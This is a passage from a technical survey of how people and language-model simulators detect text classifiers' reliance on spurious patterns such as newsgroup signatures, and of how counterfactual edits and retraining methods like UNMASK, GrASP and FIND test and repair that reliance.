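A faithful explanation helps a developer only if the developer notices something odd in it and works out what it means. User studies of explanations measure at least three different abilities:

- Choice. Participants compare the explanations of two classifiers and pick the one they expect to work better elsewhere.
- Prediction. Participants study some explanations and then predict what the classifier will do with other texts.
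- Naming. Participants state which feature of the text the classifier wrongly relies on.

People show that they have detected a fault only when they can name it. They can choose correctly between two classifiers because one set of highlights looks more sensible, without knowing what is wrong with the other classifier. They can also predict most of an accurate classifier's labels just by knowing the right answers.

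Some studies collect only ratings. In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), 20 researchers and postgraduates scored explanations from LIME and two other methods between 1 and 5 on four criteria, including relevance to the task. The word "Posting" is irrelevant to religion, so an explanation that correctly exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on it would probably get a low mark for relevance.

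### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the best-known choice study with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants knew the basics of religion but had no expertise in machine learning. They compared the support vector machine that had learned header words with a version trained on data cleaned of many words that do not generalise.

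| Classifier | Newsgroup test posts | Web pages about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier scored higher on the newsgroup test. Instead of these scores, participants saw six posts, with up to six highlighted words per classifier, and decided which classifier would do better in the real world. The study had four versions with 100 participants each. The highlights came from either LIME or a simpler procedure that removes words one at a time, and the posts were either a random selection or ones that SP-LIME picked for coverage.

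Ribeiro and colleagues found that 89% of participants chose the right classifier when they saw LIME explanations of posts selected by SP-LIME. The standard error is about three points, so this is far above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants did less well with random posts or the simpler highlights, but they were good at the task in every version.

No group worked without explanations, and *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) objects that people might have done just as well without them. That seems unlikely, since both classifiers classified the same posts and the researchers randomised which classifier appeared on which side. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on 20 Newsgroups without noticing the serious problems in the data.

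A more serious limitation is that the task requires a cleaned classifier for comparison, and a developer who has one already knows which words to remove. The header words also look out of place beside words about God and belief, which makes the choice easier than it would be for a pattern such as Reuters's frequent use of "said".

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, designed a choice task that does not depend on a cleaned classifier. They deliberately trained a worse version of each of two neural classifiers. For product reviews, they stopped training after one pass through the data. For scientific abstracts, they trained on only one narrow topic per subject, so that "physics" meant quantum physics. Participants saw the same text with each version's highlights, chose the more reasonable version and said whether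 they were confident. A confident correct answer added one point to the explanation method's score, and a confident wrong answer subtracted one. The narrow-topic classifier resembles one with a spurious pattern, but participants still did not have to say what was wrong with it.

### Naming the pattern

Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to name a fault in an image classifier rather than a text classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier got two of the ten wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, and these mistakes hinted at the cause.

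Before seeing explanations, 12 of the 27 participants mentioned snow as a possible cue and ten trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted the classifier. Some of the gain may come from looking at the same photographs twice, but that alone probably doesn't explain a rise from 12 to 25. Snow is also easy to name once a heat map marks it, whereas people may not recognise a signature from scattered highlighted words.

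The closest equivalent for text is a small study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues. They planted three patterns in separate versions of the IMDB film reviews:

- one of six neutral adjectives, inserted into positive reviews
- one of six common first names, in place of the names in positive reviews
- male pronouns in positive reviews and female pronouns in negative ones

In the test reviews, the planted words appeared equally often under both labels, so a classifier that relied on them made mistakes. Nine graduate students who worked on language processing or machine learning each completed three tasks, each with a different pattern and kind of explanation. In each task, they saw ten of the reviews the classifier had got wrong and named the words they suspected. They could also type in their own texts and see how the classifier labelled them.

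| Explanation | Average share of planted words identified | Texts tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Word scores in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Word scores in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Whole training reviews were nearly useless as explanations. Participants found an average of 3.7% of the words they were looking for, which is what nine people would average if eight found none and the ninth found a third. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that most participants gave up early with this kind of explanation. Highlighting words within the same reviews helped people much more.

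The gap between 31.6% and 47.0% is much less certain. Each kind of explanation had only nine trials, and the researchers paired explanations with patterns at random, so one kind may have had more of the easy patterns. Participants also tried more texts with the combined method, and the extra attempts may have helped them as much as the highlights did.

Even the best result is discouraging, because the conditions were favourable. The participants were specialists, they knew that particular words were misleading the classifier, and they saw only its mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues found that people who had not been warned about spurious signals did not reject a faulty image classifier. However, the planted words were ordinary in film reviews, so people might notice a fragment of a header or an e-mail address sooner.

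### Predicting what a classifier will do

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's output after seeing explanations. In forward simulation, the person reads a text and predicts the label the classifier will give it. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a text with the classifier's label and an explanation, then predicts the label for an altered version. Counterfactual simulation could suit memorised passages well, because the altered version could be the same post without its signature.

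Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use a related task in which people see only the highlighted fragments and guess the document's class. A method scores well if they guess the class that the classifier predicted. This penalises any method that exposes boilerplate. Few people would guess "atheism" from "Posting" and "Host", so an explanation that faithfully highlighted those words would score lower than one that highlighted "God" and "belief", even if the classifier had ignored both of the latter.

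UnCLE, the framework that replaces words with concepts proposed by a language model, also includes a human evaluation. *ConLUX* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024), an earlier version of the work, argues from examples that concepts are easier to understand than words. In one example, LIME attributes a film review's negative classification to "however" and "falls", while the concept version points to the film's emotional impact, direction and script.

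In the later study of UnCLE, Liu and colleagues compared one kind of concept-level explanation with another, using only images, so the study does not test that claim. Eighteen graduate students saw a picture, the label an image classifier gave it and an explanation. The explanation was either a rule from UnCLE ("if this area remains, the label stays the same") or a set of scores for regions of the picture from a rival method, EAC. The students then predicted whether each of five altered pictures would get the same label. A second task used rules about what would change the label.

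| Task | Measure | EAC scores | UnCLE rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label stays the same | "Yes" answers | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| Label stays the same | Correct when answering "yes" | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| Label changes | "Yes" answers | 29.3% | 36.1% |
| Label changes | Correct when answering "yes" | 82.8% | 97.0% |

The rules helped, but they almost give people the answer, whereas people using region scores still have to judge how much is enough. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using rules instead of scores than for UnCLE's choice of concepts.

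Liu and colleagues screened candidates by giving them a made-up, counter-intuitive explanation and keeping only those who followed it when predicting the classifier's output. They did this so that participants would not rely on their own feelings about the pictures. People who know a task are evidently tempted to give the right answer instead of the classifier's answer.

### A language model in place of the person

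User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model make the predictions instead. ConSim, a 2025 test for concept-level explanations, works in three steps:

1. The language model, or simulator, receives a description of the task and the names of the labels.
2. It may then receive concepts for each label, 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, and the concepts behind those predictions. Different versions include different parts of this material.
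3. It predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts, without explanations.

The classifier labelled half of the 40 texts correctly and half incorrectly. If the new texts have the same balance, a simulator that always gives the correct label will agree with the classifier only half the time.

Some of the researchers behind ConSim have since found serious problems with it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to word scores and to rationales, which are justifications written by a language model. It used six datasets: IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, AG News articles, short biographies labelled by occupation, and two sets of texts labelled by emotion. The four simulators were versions of Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Llama with 8 to about 15 billion parameters.

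Simulators given only the task description and label names agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time on several collections. To reach 70%, even a simulator that matched all of the classifier's correct predictions would have to match at least 40% of its mistakes. The simulators had no information about the classifier, so they presumably matched its mistakes because some texts lead both models to the same wrong label.

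Explanations added little to this. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi, concepts generally raised agreement by one to three percentage points. Word scores gave a statistically significant gain only with Qwen, and rationales gave none with any simulator. Llama did worse with every kind of explanation, though the drop was not always significant.

The content of the concepts sometimes made no difference to agreement. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for dentists with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the label. Average agreement was 71.2% with both methods.

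The clearest gains came on GoEmotions, where the simulators had to separate labels such as anger, annoyance and neutral. The classifier's F-score was only 0.541, and the simulators did poorly without explanations. Explanations seem to matter more when the simulator can't easily solve the task alone. Poché and colleagues note that their results do not prove that simulators ignore explanations. They also tested only fairly small models, without step-by-step reasoning, on kinds of text that the models probably knew well. Larger models might make better use of the same explanations.

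### Why a memorised pattern is the hard case

A simulator that predicts from a post's subject will choose "medicine" for a post about headaches and "motorcycles" for a post about engines. If the classifier assigns every post with Gordon Banks's signature to medicine, the simulator and classifier will agree on nearly all his posts, because he usually wrote about medicine. They will disagree on any post he wrote about engines, and that disagreement reveals the fault.

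If a simulator always gives the correct label, a perfect explanation of the signature can raise agreement by at most the share of test texts that the classifier gets wrong because of the signature. If 1% of posts have the signature and 2% of those are about something else, that share is 0.02%, which is too small for any realistic study to detect. Testing on equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions helps, but if the signature causes 4% of the mistakes, agreement can still rise by at most two percentage points.

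The IMDB results show how this happens in practice, although Poché and colleagues planted no pattern. All four simulators matched the reviews' correct labels more than 90% of the time when they had only the label names, with or without concepts. They matched the classifier's predictions only 45% to 53% of the time, whatever explanations they received. They were judging whether the reviewers liked the films instead of predicting what the classifier would say. Telling them to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree" did not solve the problem and generally lowered agreement.

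ConSim has a version that hides the label names behind codes such as "Class_1", so that the simulator cannot simply solve the task itself. Poché and colleagues showed that using the real label names as concepts gets around this safeguard. The names contain no information about how the classifier works, yet they raised agreement by 13.8 points over no explanation and by 2.2 points over the best genuine method, a sparse autoencoder.

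Because of that loophole, an explanation that exposes a classifier's reliance on memorised text could easily score lower than one that hides it. "Class_1 is about medicine" would let a simulator label most medical posts, while "Class_1 depends on Banks's signature" would help mainly with posts that he signed.

Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes, using several simulators and adding the label-name baseline to every comparison. For memorised patterns, the test texts should also combine the pattern with a subject from a different class, such as Banks's signature in a post about motorcycles. A person or language model that has understood the explanation will then predict "medicine", while one that relies on the subject will not.

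### Who judged the explanations readable?

The evidence from people is strongest for word-level explanations. It includes tests in which 400 participants chose between newsgroup classifiers and nine named planted words. Other studies asked people to delete suspicious words or, in a method called FIND, to judge a classifier's features, but these studies mainly aimed to repair the classifier.

There is little evidence from human studies on whether concept-level explanations of text help people find faults. The SAEfarer pilot study gave participants no known fault to find, the HI-Concept study measured how plausible the explanations looked, and the students in the UnCLE study saw only pictures.

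Language models rather than people supplied ClassifSAE's interpretability scores, ECO-Concept's judgements of its concepts and ConSim's rankings. These measures are cheap to run and repeatable, but the ConSim results are a good reason not to substitute them for a person looking for a fault.

ConLUX argues from worked examples that concepts are clearer than words. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME with simulated users, simple programs that chose between pairs of classifiers trained on data with ten artificial features. The programs automatically marked as untrustworthy every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation. This tests whether LIME displays the right features, but it assumes that users will recognise them as spurious, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues' participants often failed to do. None of these studies had people use concept-level explanations to look for a memorised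 passage in a text classifier.

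## Rewriting texts to test whether the classifier uses a pattern

People can misread an explanation, and so can a language model that takes their place. A more direct check is to edit the text and run the classifier again. The edit removes the suspected pattern but keeps the correct label, and the tester records how the classifier's probability changes:

Δp = (1/n) Σ [p(y | x̃ᵢ) − p(y | xᵢ)].

Here xᵢ is an original text, x̃ᵢ is its edited version (a counterfactual edit) and y is the label that goes with the pattern. We compare each text only with its own edited version, so differences in subject and style between signed and unsigned posts don't matter. If the edit changes nothing else important, a classifier that ignores the pattern will have a Δp close to zero.

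### Necessary, sufficient or both

Removing a pattern shows only whether the classifier needs it. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, therefore give each word two scores. Unlike the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency described earlier, which concern the correct label, these concern the classifier's own prediction. For a word w and a predicted label y,

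necessity = P[f(c without w) ≠ y | c contains w and f(c) = y],

sufficiency = P[f(c with w) = y | c lacks w and f(c) ≠ y],

where f is the classifier and c is a text similar to the original. In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity for the label "hate speech", because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, because most sentences about women are harmless. An author's signature should score close to zero on both.

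The two scores can reveal a fault that a single score does not show. Balkır and colleagues compared six BERT classifiers on test sentences about women and Muslims. SHAP gave "Muslims" almost the same importance in two of them that were trained to detect abuse (0.39 and 0.37), but the word's sufficiency was 0.82 in the first and 0.41 in the second. The first wrongly flagged 78% of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims, and the second 22%.

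### Deleting or swapping a signature

Deleting a signature tests its necessity, and pasting it into other posts tests its sufficiency. Swapping signatures between two classes does both. The following numbers are invented. A classifier sorts posts into medicine and motorcycles by adding up log-odds for medicine: 1.4 for a typical medical text, −2.9 for a typical motorcycling text, 3.5 for Gordon Banks's signature and −2 for the signature of a regular motorcycling contributor. It gives these probabilities of "medicine":

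| Text of the post | No signature | Banks's signature | Motorcyclist's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Motorcycling | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Deleting Banks's signature from a medical post lowers the probability of the medical label by 19 points and leaves the label unchanged. Pasting it into an unsigned motorcycling post raises that probability by 59 points and changes the label to medical. Both edits change the log-odds by exactly 3.5, but the deletion changes the probability less because the medical text is already strong evidence for the same label. Banks nearly always wrote about medicine, so a tester who only deletes his signature will underestimate how much it can change the probability.

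Swapping the signatures in the medical post lowers the probability by 64 points. This drop combines the effects of removing one signature and adding another, and separating them requires the unsigned versions. A signature from someone absent from the training data is a useful control for testing whether the classifier responds to Banks's words or to signatures in general.

Fluent rewriting is more useful when deletion would leave a broken sentence. Balkır and colleagues blanked out words and had a language model fill the gaps with phrases of one to seven tokens. They trained the model only on harmless comments because it might otherwise write something hateful next to "Muslims", and the test would then wrongly attribute the effect of the new text to that word.

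Hiding one word at a time and having a model fill the gap works poorly on memorised passages. Balkır and colleagues note that BERT predicts a hidden word correctly about half the time, which makes predictable words look unimportant. A model trained on Banks's posts would probably put "chastity" back into his quotation, so it is better to remove the whole signature at once.

### How UNMASK finds and tests patterns

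UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates the search as well as the test:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a Python expression that is true or false for any text. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the expressions, and GPT-4o corrects the faulty ones.
2. A program runs the expressions on all the examples, which it has split into two parts. A pattern survives if it has a statistically significant link to a label, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, in both parts.
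3. The classifier labels texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. The pattern goes forward if the classifier wrongly chooses the associated label more often than it chooses that label on texts without the pattern.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern. The Python expression confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the edited text without seeing the original label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again.
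5. The pattern counts as confirmed if the probability of its label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. After duplicates and faulty expressions were removed, 172 remained. The ten with the best combined scores for odds ratio, coverage and precision were used in the later steps. The whole run cost about $10 in model fees.

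The first step could easily miss a signature. If 20 of the 5,000 texts had it, only one or two of the 125 batches would contain it more than once, and the prompt instructs GPT-4o to ignore patterns that occur in a single example.

### Ten patterns in MNLI

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The table lists six of the ten patterns and, for each, the average change in BERT's probability for the associated label.

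| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Is", "was", "are" or "there", then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
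| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradicts | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava use the last pattern as their main example of a strong correlation that the classifiers do not use, but "not confirmed" would be more accurate. Its average fall of 7.4 points was larger than two of the confirmed falls, but it came from only 27 pairs. They calculate a statistical power of 0.34, so the test would miss a real effect of the observed size about two times in three. Anyone testing a rare signature will face the same problem and will need more edits before concluding that the classifier does not use it.

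The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better supported, at least for the fourth pattern in the table. Both models received the same 78 edited pairs, and RoBERTa's output hardly changed (t = −0.11).

This comparison also helps with a weakness in the edits, which sometimes change the correct label. A graduate-level reviewer checked 50 of the edited MNLI pairs and found that the correct label was unchanged in 45. If a tenth of all the edits changed it, even a perfect classifier could show a fall of up to ten points, which is larger than several of the confirmed effects. The five failures were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely", so the true distortion is probably much smaller. RoBERTa's steady output suggests that it was small for the fourth pattern, since most classifiers should respond when the correct label changes.

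An edit can also remove too little. In one published example, the first sentence says that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may be pagodas, and the second denies it because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o reworded the denial using "cannot" and "unknown". The expression used to detect negation matches "can't" but not "cannot", so the negation was counted as removed. A classifier that treats all negations alike might not change its output, and the test would understate its reliance on them.

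### A null result on film reviews

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to a BERT classifier of film reviews. It found ten patterns in each of two collections, IMDB and SST-2. Nearly all were lists of words such as "terrible" or "superb". Eight patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2 had enough examples to test, and the tests confirmed none of them. The average changes were −0.67 points on IMDB and −0.26 points on SST-2.

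They give two conflicting explanations for this result. In the main text, they say they expected it because the task measures sentiment words. In an appendix, they say the classifier has learned to ignore these words. But if the task measures these words, a good classifier should use them.

A simpler explanation is that the edits had to preserve the sentiment. An editor who removes "terrible" from a hostile review must leave or add other hostile wording, and IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so there is usually plenty left. The test therefore measured whether particular words mattered when the rest of the review expressed the same opinion. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions for these patterns from BERT's activations, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They regard this as a much coarser intervention that destroys the sentiment information as a whole, but the drop is hard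 to reconcile with a classifier that ignores such words.

Their results on toxic comments also suggest that the test doesn't filter out words that belong to the task. On CivilComments, a collection of reader comments labelled for toxicity, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest effect they found. Such insults are directly relevant to whether a comment is toxic, just as "terrible" is to whether a review is negative.

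None of the ten IMDB patterns was the reviewer's own score, such as "8/10", although other researchers had already shown that BERT classifiers use these scores. A Python expression could easily detect a high or low score. The language model may not have proposed such an expression, or the pattern may have ranked below the top ten.

### Retraining the last layer

UNMASK's expressions can also help to repair a classifier through deep feature reweighting, a method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). They argue that networks often learn the right features but give too much weight to the wrong ones. Their clearest evidence comes from images of land birds and water birds, where the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group of images was 73.8%, but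 it rose to 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, so the network had learned to recognise the birds well.

A neural classifier's last layer computes Wz + b, where z is the list of activations for the text and W and b are learned weights. Deep feature reweighting keeps the network that produces z, discards W and b, and fits new ones on a small set of texts with equal numbers from each group. For Banks's signature, the four groups would be medical posts with and without it, and other posts with and without it. The signature does not predict the label in this balanced set, so giving it weight would not improve the new layer's predictions there.

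On CivilComments, Kirichenko and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among 16 groups formed from two labels and eight identities such as "Muslim" or "female". Deep feature reweighting raised it from 55.6% to 70.1% for BERT, while average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. On MNLI, with groups based on negation, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

These experiments needed texts that people had already sorted into groups, but Ravuru and Srivastava sorted texts with their expressions instead. Six of the ten CivilComments patterns contained words for the identities in the benchmark, although the search used no identity labels. With nine patterns, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. Hand-made groups gave a slightly lower worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, but a slightly larger gain (14.5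 points against 12.9) because the starting accuracy was lower.

The search itself contributed to the gain. With the same repair method, groups based on the ten single words most strongly linked to a label gave 64.8%. Filtering such words through UNMASK's statistical tests gave 68.2%, and using GPT-4o's proposals without the tests gave 65.1%.

When the pattern is a signature, the smallest group will often be too small. Kirichenko and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, so if Banks posted only three times outside the medical newsgroup, each group would keep only three posts. Pasting his signature into other people's posts would be an easy way to enlarge the smallest group.

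### A repair that works on one task and fails on another

On MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava had more success with a product of experts. This method trains the classifier alongside a small model that receives only the listed patterns, and multiplies their predicted probabilities. The classifier then gains little by learning what the patterns already predict. After training, the classifier runs without the small model. One version also gives more weight to texts with a rare combination of pattern and label.

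The table shows BERT's results. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, but in half of them the second sentence does not follow from the first.

| Training | CivilComments, worst group | MNLI, worst group | HANS, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0% | 62.1% | 52.4% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.8% | 37.9% | No clear gain |
| Whole network retrained on balanced groups | 67.0% | 68.6% | 56.8% |
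| Product of experts | 66.0% | 71.3% | 63.8% |
| Product of experts, weighted | 64.7% | 73.2% | 65.0% |

The ranking of methods almost completely reverses between tasks. Retraining the last layer worked best on CivilComments but did very badly on MNLI, where the weighted product of experts did best and gained 12.6 points on HANS. That gain can reflect more than reduced reliance on shared words, because HANS also tests grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as passive sentences. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large was right on only 56.2% of the HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow, but on 93.6% of comparable MNLI pairs with many shared words.

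Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that retraining only the last layer cannot correct syntactic patterns spread across three labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues improved BERT on MNLI this way. They used held-out texts and groups based on negation alone, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava took their groups from the training data and pooled several patterns. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that reusing training data works less well, but reusing it did not prevent the improvement on CivilComments.

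The kind of pattern may matter too. Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels in two versions of MNLI, then trained RoBERTa-large on one group of texts and tested it on another. Accuracy was similar on both groups when they differed only in whether the text ended in "!!", but it varied widely when they differed in how many words the sentences shared, because shared words are part of the evidence a reader needs. A signature is much more like "!!", so balanced groups should work better for memorised patterns than for negation or shared words, although neither study tested a signature.

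A smaller Δp does not guarantee a better classifier. Retraining BERT's last layer on MNLI reduced the average effect of the confirmed patterns by 62%, but worst-group accuracy fell sharply. A repair can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. With the product of experts on CivilComments, UNMASK's patterns gave higher accuracy than simpler word lists on harmless comments but lower accuracy on toxic ones, for all eight identities.

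### What else changes in an edit

When several patterns occur in the same text, UNMASK normally removes them together, as it did with four in the Nepal example, and attributes the full change to each. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured effect is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. On CivilComments, removing interjections along with any other patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24.3 points. When the researchers removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.068).

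The unrequested changes that language models make, described earlier, can also distort the measurement. Reber and colleagues showed this by adding typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. Whether a review begins with a vowel should not affect a reward model's score. But GPT-4o also corrected the errors when it changed the openings, so comparing originals with rewrites showed a false effect, which grew as they added more errors. Their remedy of rewriting twice kept the estimate near zero.

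They repeated the test with a DistilBERT sentiment classifier and an artificial link between long reviews and praise. A single rewrite gave nearly the right answer, although its error grew as the link became stronger. The error from a careless rewrite evidently depends on what the classifier responds to.

### Joining concepts to exact tests

A Python expression can detect a signature, a header or the phrase "redirect talk" without error, but it can't detect sarcasm, a medical subject or the house style of a news agency. Ravuru and Srivastava say that UNMASK misses such patterns. Researchers can look for them with concept-level methods, but then need to test separately whether the classifier uses the patterns they find.

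*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) combines finding concepts with rewriting texts, for classifiers that are themselves large language models. The model proposes concepts that separate its predicted labels, then rewrites texts to strengthen or weaken one concept at a time. It accepts a rewrite only if the target concept changes as intended and no more than one or two others change. If a rewrite fails, it tries up to five more times.

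This check covers only the concepts on the list. In one of the paper's examples, "a strong headache that gets worse in the light" becomes "a strong headache since this morning". The rewrite removes the sensitivity to light but adds a time of onset. If time of onset is not a listed concept, the method will treat the edit as having changed only the sensitivity to light. It would also miss a dropped signature if signatures were not listed. UnCLE's rewriting accuracy of about 97% likewise covers only listed concepts.

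Matching is an alternative to rewriting that compares existing texts that are similar apart from the concept. *LIBERTy* tested several ways of estimating a concept's effect on a classifier, and matching was the best overall. It avoids a language model's unrequested corrections, but it needs enough similar texts, and Banks may have left few unsigned posts. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders both to suggest features and to generate texts that vary in them. They then correct statistically for other properties that vary along with the feature, because simple comparisons were badly biased.

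For memorised text, the most practical combination is to use a concept-level method to find a suspected pattern and an exact edit to test it. Suppose an autoencoder feature is named "medical advice", but the passages that activate it most strongly all end with Banks's quotation. A developer can write a regular expression that matches the quotation and use it to swap the quotation between medical and motorcycling posts. This changes the text itself, whereas HI-Concept's impact score comes from switching off a concept in a reconstruction of the activations. If the predicted label changes with the quotation, the feature's name was wrong. The same expression can also check whether the language model dropped the signature from any fluent rewrite without being told to.

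## Cleaning the data, switching off features and retraining

Once an edit confirms that a classifier relies on a signature, the developer can change the texts, the features inside the classifier or the set of training examples. That confirmation is worth getting first, because when Ravuru and Srivastava also tried correcting a film-review classifier for patterns that had failed their test, it did not help.

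### Letting people delete words

Ribeiro and colleagues asked people with no training in machine learning to repair the support vector machine that had learned newsgroup headers. Each participant saw ten posts, each with ten words highlighted by LIME, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Ten people did the first round, which produced ten classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, and five more on each of the resulting 50, so the third round produced 250 classifiers.

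The researchers measured success by accuracy on their web pages about atheism and Christianity, which the participants did not know existed. Accuracy started at 57.3%, compared with 69.0% for the version the researchers had cleaned themselves. The researchers show the later accuracies only in a graph, but describe the final classifiers as generalising much better. Participants improved accuracy more when SP-LIME chose the posts than when the posts were chosen at random.

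Three rounds of cleaning took under 11 minutes. With SP-LIME, sequences of three participants removed an average of 200 words, and at least half of the participants agreed on 174 of them. But three rounds of ten posts can display at most 300 different words, so participants removed at least two thirds of the words they saw. They probably removed some useful words along with the headers and names.

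### Listing strings with GrASP

The LIME participants could delete only words that appeared in the explanations they saw. *GrASP* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that searches the labelled texts without using a classifier. It tags each word with attributes such as its dictionary form, part of speech and broader category, then combines the attributes into sequences that are common under one label and rare under the other. For example, one pattern covers "baptism", "confession" and "Eucharist" because all three are sacraments. A person can accept or reject these words as a group.

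The researchers compared newsgroup posts about Christianity with posts about atheism and miscellaneous religion. They kept 133 patterns with a precision of at least 75% and flagged 40 as irrelevant, including the names "keith" and "mozumder", the word "cheers" and a sequence of punctuation marks. They removed every training post that matched a flagged pattern and trained a small convolutional network on the rest. They trained a second network on a random sample of the original posts, with as many posts in each class as the cleaned set, so the size of the training set could not explain any difference between the two networks.

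The filtered version was 80.0% accurate on newsgroup posts, compared with 81.0% for the random sample. On the religion web pages, the figures were 72.5% and 67.4%. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the standard deviations on the web pages were 6 and 3 points. The gain on the web pages is promising but could be chance, because it is only about 1.7 standard errors.

The researchers dropped whole posts for simplicity, but this is wasteful, since a post that ends in "cheers" may contain a good argument. The flagged patterns would be more useful as a list of strings to delete. GrASP also allows gaps between words, so it could match a quotation even when each line begins with a different symbol.

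GrASP's default ranking works poorly for rare signatures because it uses information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the label. Suppose a signature appears in 20 of 600 medical posts and in none of 600 others. Its precision is 100%, but its information gain is only 0.017 bits. An ordinary word that appears in 300 of the medical posts and 100 of the others has a precision of only 75% but a gain of 0.093 bits, so it ranks far higher. Users can supply their own ranking, and one that favours precision suits this search better.

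### Switching off features with FIND

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) has people judge a classifier's internal features instead of its words. The classifiers are small convolutional networks with 30 features, each of which responds to runs of two, three or four words. For each feature, ten crowd workers see a word cloud of the runs that activated it in the training texts, with larger type for stronger activation. They choose the label that the cloud fits, or answer that it could be either. If the majority's answer differs from the label that the feature supports in the network, the developer switches the feature off.

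The switch is a masking matrix, Q, in the network's final layer:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b).

Here f is the list of 30 feature values, W and b are the layer's weights and constants, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Q starts as all ones. Setting column i of Q to zero disconnects feature i from every label. The developer then retrains W and b on the original data and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

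The first of three experiments tested whether people can judge features from word clouds. The networks had learned from only 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews, so some features were poor. The researchers sorted the features into three groups of ten by their crowd scores. On restaurant reviews, the F-score was 0.732 with all the features, 0.676 without the best-rated ten and 0.743 without the worst-rated ten. On product reviews, it fell from 0.829 to 0.744 without the best-rated ten, but only to 0.821 without the worst-rated ten. The ratings were therefore informative for these networks, but not for LSTMs, where removing the best-rated ten barely changed the score on restaurant reviews (0.799 to 0.798). Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds described the LSTM features badly.

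The second experiment concerned gender bias in two tasks, telling surgeons from nurses by their biographies and detecting abusive language. Each "gap" below is the sum of two absolute differences from the overall error rate, one for texts about men and one for texts about women, so lower is better.

| Task | Measure | Before | Crowd votes | One strict annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | False-positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
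| Surgeon or nurse | False-negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Surgeon or nurse | F-score | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not | False-positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive or not | False-negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
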